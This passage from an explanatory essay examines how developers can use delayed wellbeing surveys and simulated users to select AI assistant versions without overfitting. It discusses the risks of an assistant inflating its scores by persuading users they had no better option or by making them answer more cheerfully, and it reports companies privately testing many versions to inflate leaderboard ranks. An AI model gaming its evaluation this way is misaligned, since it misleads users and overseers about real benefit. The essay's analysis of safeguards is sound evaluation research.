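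More comparisons won't help if the conversations being compared are about different things. People who talk about a divorce may have more regrets than people who talk about buying a bicycle, whatever the assistant tells them. A developer can reduce the risk of mistaking the topic's effect for the assistant's by comparing people who came with similar problems and were randomly assigned a version of the assistant. It would also have to check whether the assistant lowers reported regret by persuading people that they had no better option. Repeated training on these comparisons can optimize for low reported regret as strongly as any other form of RL.

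### Simulating what happens next

A developer could avoid the wait by using a language model to simulate the user's future. In hindsight simulation, the model simulates what might happen after someone follows the assistant's advice, and a rater judges the advice after seeing the simulated outcome. The developer can also rerun the simulation from the same moment with a different reply.

Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, tested a version of this for emotional support conversations. They built a simulated user, MindFlow, with an emotional state, a description of what the person is thinking, and a changing need for either comfort or guidance. At a given point in a conversation, the assistant writes four candidate replies. The software restores the simulated user to the same state before each reply, plays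 out the next few turns, and measures how much the user's emotional state and thinking improve. It weights the two improvements by what the user needed at that point and uses GRPO to make the better replies more likely.

Bo and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 450 user profiles, kept 50 for validation and tested it on another 100. Simulated users' average score rose from 58.9 with the original model to 79.1, compared with 66.9 for the strongest rival method. Looking two turns ahead worked best. Scoring only the change to the next turn gave an average of 75.4, so some effects of a reply took longer to appear. Looking three turns ahead was worse than two, which the researchers attribute to noise from later replies. They ran into the same credit assignment problem that arises over 90 days, though their horizon was much shorter.

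MindFlow provided both the rewards and the main test scores, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning how MindFlow responds. When Bo and colleagues changed how the simulated users' emotions affected their openness to guidance, the model's lead over its strongest rival fell from 12.2 points to 3.5. This suggests that much of the original lead was specific to the simulator. Some evidence from outside the simulator also favours the new model. On a benchmark based on real counselling dialogues, its replies scored 3.11 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.96 for the rival, and four human judges who compared complete conversations generally preferred the new model.

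None of these results came from asking real users how they were doing afterwards. A simulator can generate as many simulated outcomes as RL needs, so it doesn't limit optimization pressure, and its errors matter most when training leads to conversations unlike those its designers had in mind. For example, MindFlow's conversations last at most ten turns, so a simulated user's improvement by the end of one doesn't show what happens to someone who comes back for the same comfort every night for three months.

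## How can delayed outcomes stay a reliable check over many releases?

Delayed outcomes can stay a reliable check over many releases if the developer uses them sparingly and keeps at least one measure out of both training and selection. Choosing one version from four applies little optimization pressure, but repeating this for every release, with each new set of candidates built from the last winner, gradually optimizes the assistant for the survey.

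### How repeated selection comes to resemble training

In the simplest case, a developer keeps a change to the model only if it raises the chosen measure in an A/B test. Each yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, but hundreds of them amount to a kind of evolutionary search for changes that raise the measure. The process also resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, where a reward of 1 adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat what it just did and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged.

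The comparison with evolution isn't exact, because engineers design their updates, whereas mutations are random. The total selection pressure is also still small, since a hundred tested updates supply at most 100 bits, while RL on user ratings can draw on millions of ratings. But companies are investing in this kind of testing. OpenAI bought Statsig, an A/B testing company, in September 2025 and put its founder in charge of the technology behind its applications.

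Choosing among four versions applies 0.64 nats of selection pressure by the best-of-n formula. If each winner is the starting point for the next four candidates, the nats add up. Twelve rounds a year apply about 7.6 nats, as much as a single choice among 5,600 versions. A 90-day outcome allows only four rounds a year, which apply 2.5 nats, about as much as a single choice among 34 versions.

These figures are rough upper limits. They measure how much the whole series of releases differs from the series that random choices would have produced. The final version alone can't differ by more than that, and it usually differs by less because some early choices stop mattering. Noise in the survey reduces the figure further, since some choices then depend on luck rather than on the versions themselves.

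Repeated selection can still change an assistant a lot. With perfect knowledge, each round gains 1.03σ, where σ is the spread in true effects between versions, so twelve rounds gain 12.4σ. Picking the best of 5,600 versions from a single pool would gain only about 3.7σ. Repeated selection gains more because each round starts from the last winner and can reach versions that would have been almost impossible in the first pool. In the earlier example, with σ at 0.03 standard deviations and 2,500 users per version, four rounds would raise life satisfaction by about 0.10 standard deviations. This optimistically assumes that improvements are as easy to find in the fourth round as in the first.

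In the example where reassuring replies do the most good at ten a week, a developer that surveys new users in every round would move towards ten and stop there if the survey tracks wellbeing, because each round measures the actual effect again. But a version that only made people answer more cheerfully would also be selected, and later rounds could strengthen that effect.

### What developers learn from the winners

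The nats measure only the choice among finished versions, but the survey results also influence what developers build next. Suppose version C wins and happens to give short replies, and developers then build four candidates for the next quarter that all give short replies. The survey has shifted the whole pool, and the 0.64 nats for the next choice don't include that shift. If someone also added a small reward for brevity to the RL stage, the survey would be influencing training even though no reward model had used a survey answer.

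How much influence passes this way depends on what the developers see. The name of the winner among four versions gives them at most two bits of information. Four averages, broken down by age group and area of life, give them far more. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews results showing that an analyst can control bias in later stages of an analysis by limiting what earlier stages reveal. Those results concern statistical error, but the same limit would presumably also make developers slower to learn, unintentionally, how to tailor the assistant to the survey. The drawback is that a team told only that version C won does not know why.

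### Does repeated use wear out a test?

If a developer keeps using the same participants and questionnaire, it may fit its versions to the quirks of that group or to the flaws of the questionnaire. Recruiting new participants solves the first problem but not the second.

For years, machine-learning researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images, kept whichever scored best, and built on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two benchmarks after almost a decade of heavy use. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

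The most accurate models tended to lose the least accuracy on the new images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. This is encouraging for a developer choosing between versions, because the order of the versions matters more than their scores.

Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants build models to predict hidden answers. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and a private part decides the final ranking. The most popular competition scored by accuracy had more than 35,000 submissions. Any overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point, even among the best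 submissions.

The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples and another whose roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. Wellbeing research could have the same problem as the second competition, because half a million responses from 1,000 users are evidence about only 1,000 people.

These results provide little evidence about flaws in the questionnaire, because an assistant can change how its users answer a survey, and an image classifier has no such effect on the photographs it labels.

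Repeated selection has caused more trouble on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. If the reported margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high.

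Singh and colleagues also trained on Arena data. When they raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from nothing to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. On the Arena's scale, where a ten-to-one favourite is 400 points ahead, that is worth roughly 200 points. Choosing the better of two different versions of another model gained 38 at most. The conversion is crude, but training clearly gained more, and much of the gain was specific to the measure. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.)

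Releasing the luckiest of several equally good versions does users no harm, but using its score to measure progress overstates the improvement. In the example with 2,500 users per version, a developer that added up four winners' measured leads would claim an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations when the true improvement was 0.10.

### Limiting what the data reveal

Russo and Zou prove a limit on this kind of exaggeration. Let s be the standard error of each version's average, and let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the noise in the averages and the choice of winner. On average, the winner's score is too high by at most

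s√(2I).

For four versions, I is at most log 4. With 2,500 users per version, s is 0.02 and the limit is 0.033 standard deviations. If the four versions were truly equal, the exaggeration would be 0.021. The exaggeration is smaller when one version is clearly better, because the choice then depends less on noise. If the estimate comes from a separate group of users, I is zero and there is no exaggeration.

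The information adds up when a developer keeps reusing the same answers. New versions need new surveys, but a developer might well use one set of old answers to test a long series of models that predict survey totals. Twelve choices among four predictors could draw up to 16.6 nats of information from those answers. With the same standard error, the limit would rise to 0.115.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates how reusing a holdout, the data an analyst sets aside for testing, can make it unreliable. The simulation used 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, so no model could truly be right more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst kept variables that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and the holdout, then combined 500 of them into a model that scored over 63% on the holdout.

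Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls access to the holdout:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a predictor's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two figures are close, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
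5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. It can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them count against its budget.

Wellbeing effects are hard to measure precisely enough because they can be small. An effect of 0.2 points is only 0.7% of the Satisfaction With Life Scale's 30-point range. The number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the error the developer can tolerate. Even ignoring the formula's constants and logarithms, an error as small as this effect requires more than 20,000 users.

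*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) shows that similar protection is possible when each answer comes from a small random sample of the data and has only a few possible values. With 10,000 users, random groups of 100 and yes-or-no answers, the extra bias should stay small for roughly the first 50 questions. But an average over 100 users has a standard error of 0.1, more than three times the assumed spread between versions.

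### Safeguards and what they cost

Testing the winner again on a fresh cohort gives a score that isn't inflated by the luck that helped it win. If the developer waits for those results before releasing the winner, each release takes two 90-day surveys, and the number of rounds falls from four a year to two. The developer can avoid this delay by releasing the winner first and randomly keeping some users on the previous version for comparison.

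The developer could also keep a small group on last year's version. If four rounds have raised life satisfaction by 0.10, about 1,600 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting one round's gain of 0.026 would take about 23,000 per group. People in the old group would miss a year of other improvements, so they should be volunteers, and they would still need any urgent safety fixes. Using the same survey again would repeat its flaws.

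Another safeguard is to set a minimum score and use other criteria, such as cost or testers' opinions, to choose among the versions that meet it. Whether this reduces the pressure depends on how strict the minimum is. The table assumes perfect knowledge of the versions' effects.

| Rule in each round | Nats per round | Nats in four rounds | Nats in twelve rounds | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
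| Best of four | 0.64 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 1.03σ |
| Best of two | 0.19 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.56σ |
| Any version in the top half | 0.69 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 0.80σ |
| Any version outside the bottom tenth | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.19σ |

A minimum that rejects half of all versions applies slightly more pressure than picking the best of four and gains less. A lenient minimum applies very little pressure but gives up about four fifths of the gain, which makes sense for a developer that mainly wants to avoid harm.

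Suppose the developer tests each new version against the current one, with 2,500 users on each, and rejects it if their average life satisfaction is more than 0.05 standard deviations lower. A version that truly lowers life satisfaction by 0.10 standard deviations would pass 4% of the time, and a harmless version would fail equally often. But if the team submitted ten slightly altered copies of the harmful version, each tested on new users, the chance that at least one passed would be 32%. The developer therefore also has to limit the number of attempts.

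Singh and colleagues recommend such a limit for Chatbot Arena, for example three versions per company at a time, and want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently. A developer could adopt both rules internally. Testing fewer candidates would give up some of the possible gain, as the table shows, but the developer could test each one on more people. A permanent record of rejected versions would also show how many versions the developer had tried before selecting one.

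Even if survey answers are kept out of the reward model, training could still raise them by rewarding replies that users call supportive. One solution is to copy Kaggle and divide the outcomes into public and private ones. The developer would use life satisfaction, the public outcome, to choose versions. Once a year, an independent team would compare the current version with last year's on private outcomes, such as sleep or time with friends. If life satisfaction had kept rising but the private outcomes had not improved, the survey would probably be becoming a less reliable measure of wellbeing. The drawback is that developers can't use the private outcomes to improve the assistant in the meantime.

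Expert reviewers can notice faults that no survey question covers, but their reviews take time and will sometimes block a good version. If the reviewers write down their doubts before the survey results arrive, the developer can later find out how often those doubts were justified.

Reviewers and tests are useful only if the company is willing to act on them, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment tests. The company had expected to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would give up a capable model over a small fall in life satisfaction.

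An earlier decision concerned wellbeing more directly. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, says OpenAI indefinitely halted an "adult mode" in March because it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect people. Newser also calls the project a "side quest", so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons too.

### What if training produces no good version?

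These safeguards protect the developer's ability to choose well, but the developer can only choose from the versions that training produces. Suppose that training on user approval lowers life satisfaction by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, and that versions vary around that average by 0.03. Picking the best of four versions would recover about 0.03 standard deviations, and the chance that even one of the four would make up the whole loss is about one in 600.

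Four rounds of selection could recover the loss in about a year if nothing else changed. But more RL on user ratings before each release may undo the gains. Anderson and colleagues warn that continued optimization may similarly erode the benefits of better product design.

The best response is to test a wider range of candidate models. One could be trained without thumbs-up ratings, and another with less weight on them. A difference of 0.10 between two training methods would be fairly easy to detect with about 1,600 users on each. The result would also be more useful than a choice between finished models, because the developer could apply it to every later version.

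This does let the survey influence training, which is how repeated selection makes a check less reliable. But a choice between two training methods passes on at most one bit of information from the survey. A better set of candidates seems worth the small loss of reliability from making such a choice once or twice a year.

### When could an outcome move into training?

Anderson and colleagues want developers to validate follow-up measures before training on them, but say little about what that validation should involve. At a minimum, developers need to show that the assistant affects the outcome. For example, if one version reduces regret about decisions, it should do so again in a new randomized cohort.

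When the delayed outcome improves, a measure that has different weaknesses should also improve, such as a friend's opinion of how the person is doing. Suppose the developer compares ten pairs of versions on both measures. If the measures were unrelated, they would favour the same version in at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time. If every pair truly differed by 0.05 standard deviations on both measures, in the same direction, they would agree that often about 83% of the time with 2,500 users per version for each measure. Different users should supply the two measures, because one person's good mood could affect both. Recruiting that many friends would be expensive.

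The next step would be a small trial in which the developer trains one candidate lightly on regret, leaves another unchanged, and randomly assigns users to the two. If regret fell and friends' opinions improved by a similar amount, the developer could train a little further and test again. If only regret improved, the developer should stop training on it. A 90-day follow-up allows about four of these steps a year.

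A developer that starts training on an outcome also needs a different outcome to check its releases. For example, once training rewards low regret, low regret is weaker evidence that the assistant is helping. A developer that trusts only one outcome should keep it for choosing between versions. If it trusts several, it could train on those most closely tied to the conversation, such as regret or progress towards a goal, and keep life satisfaction for choosing between versions.
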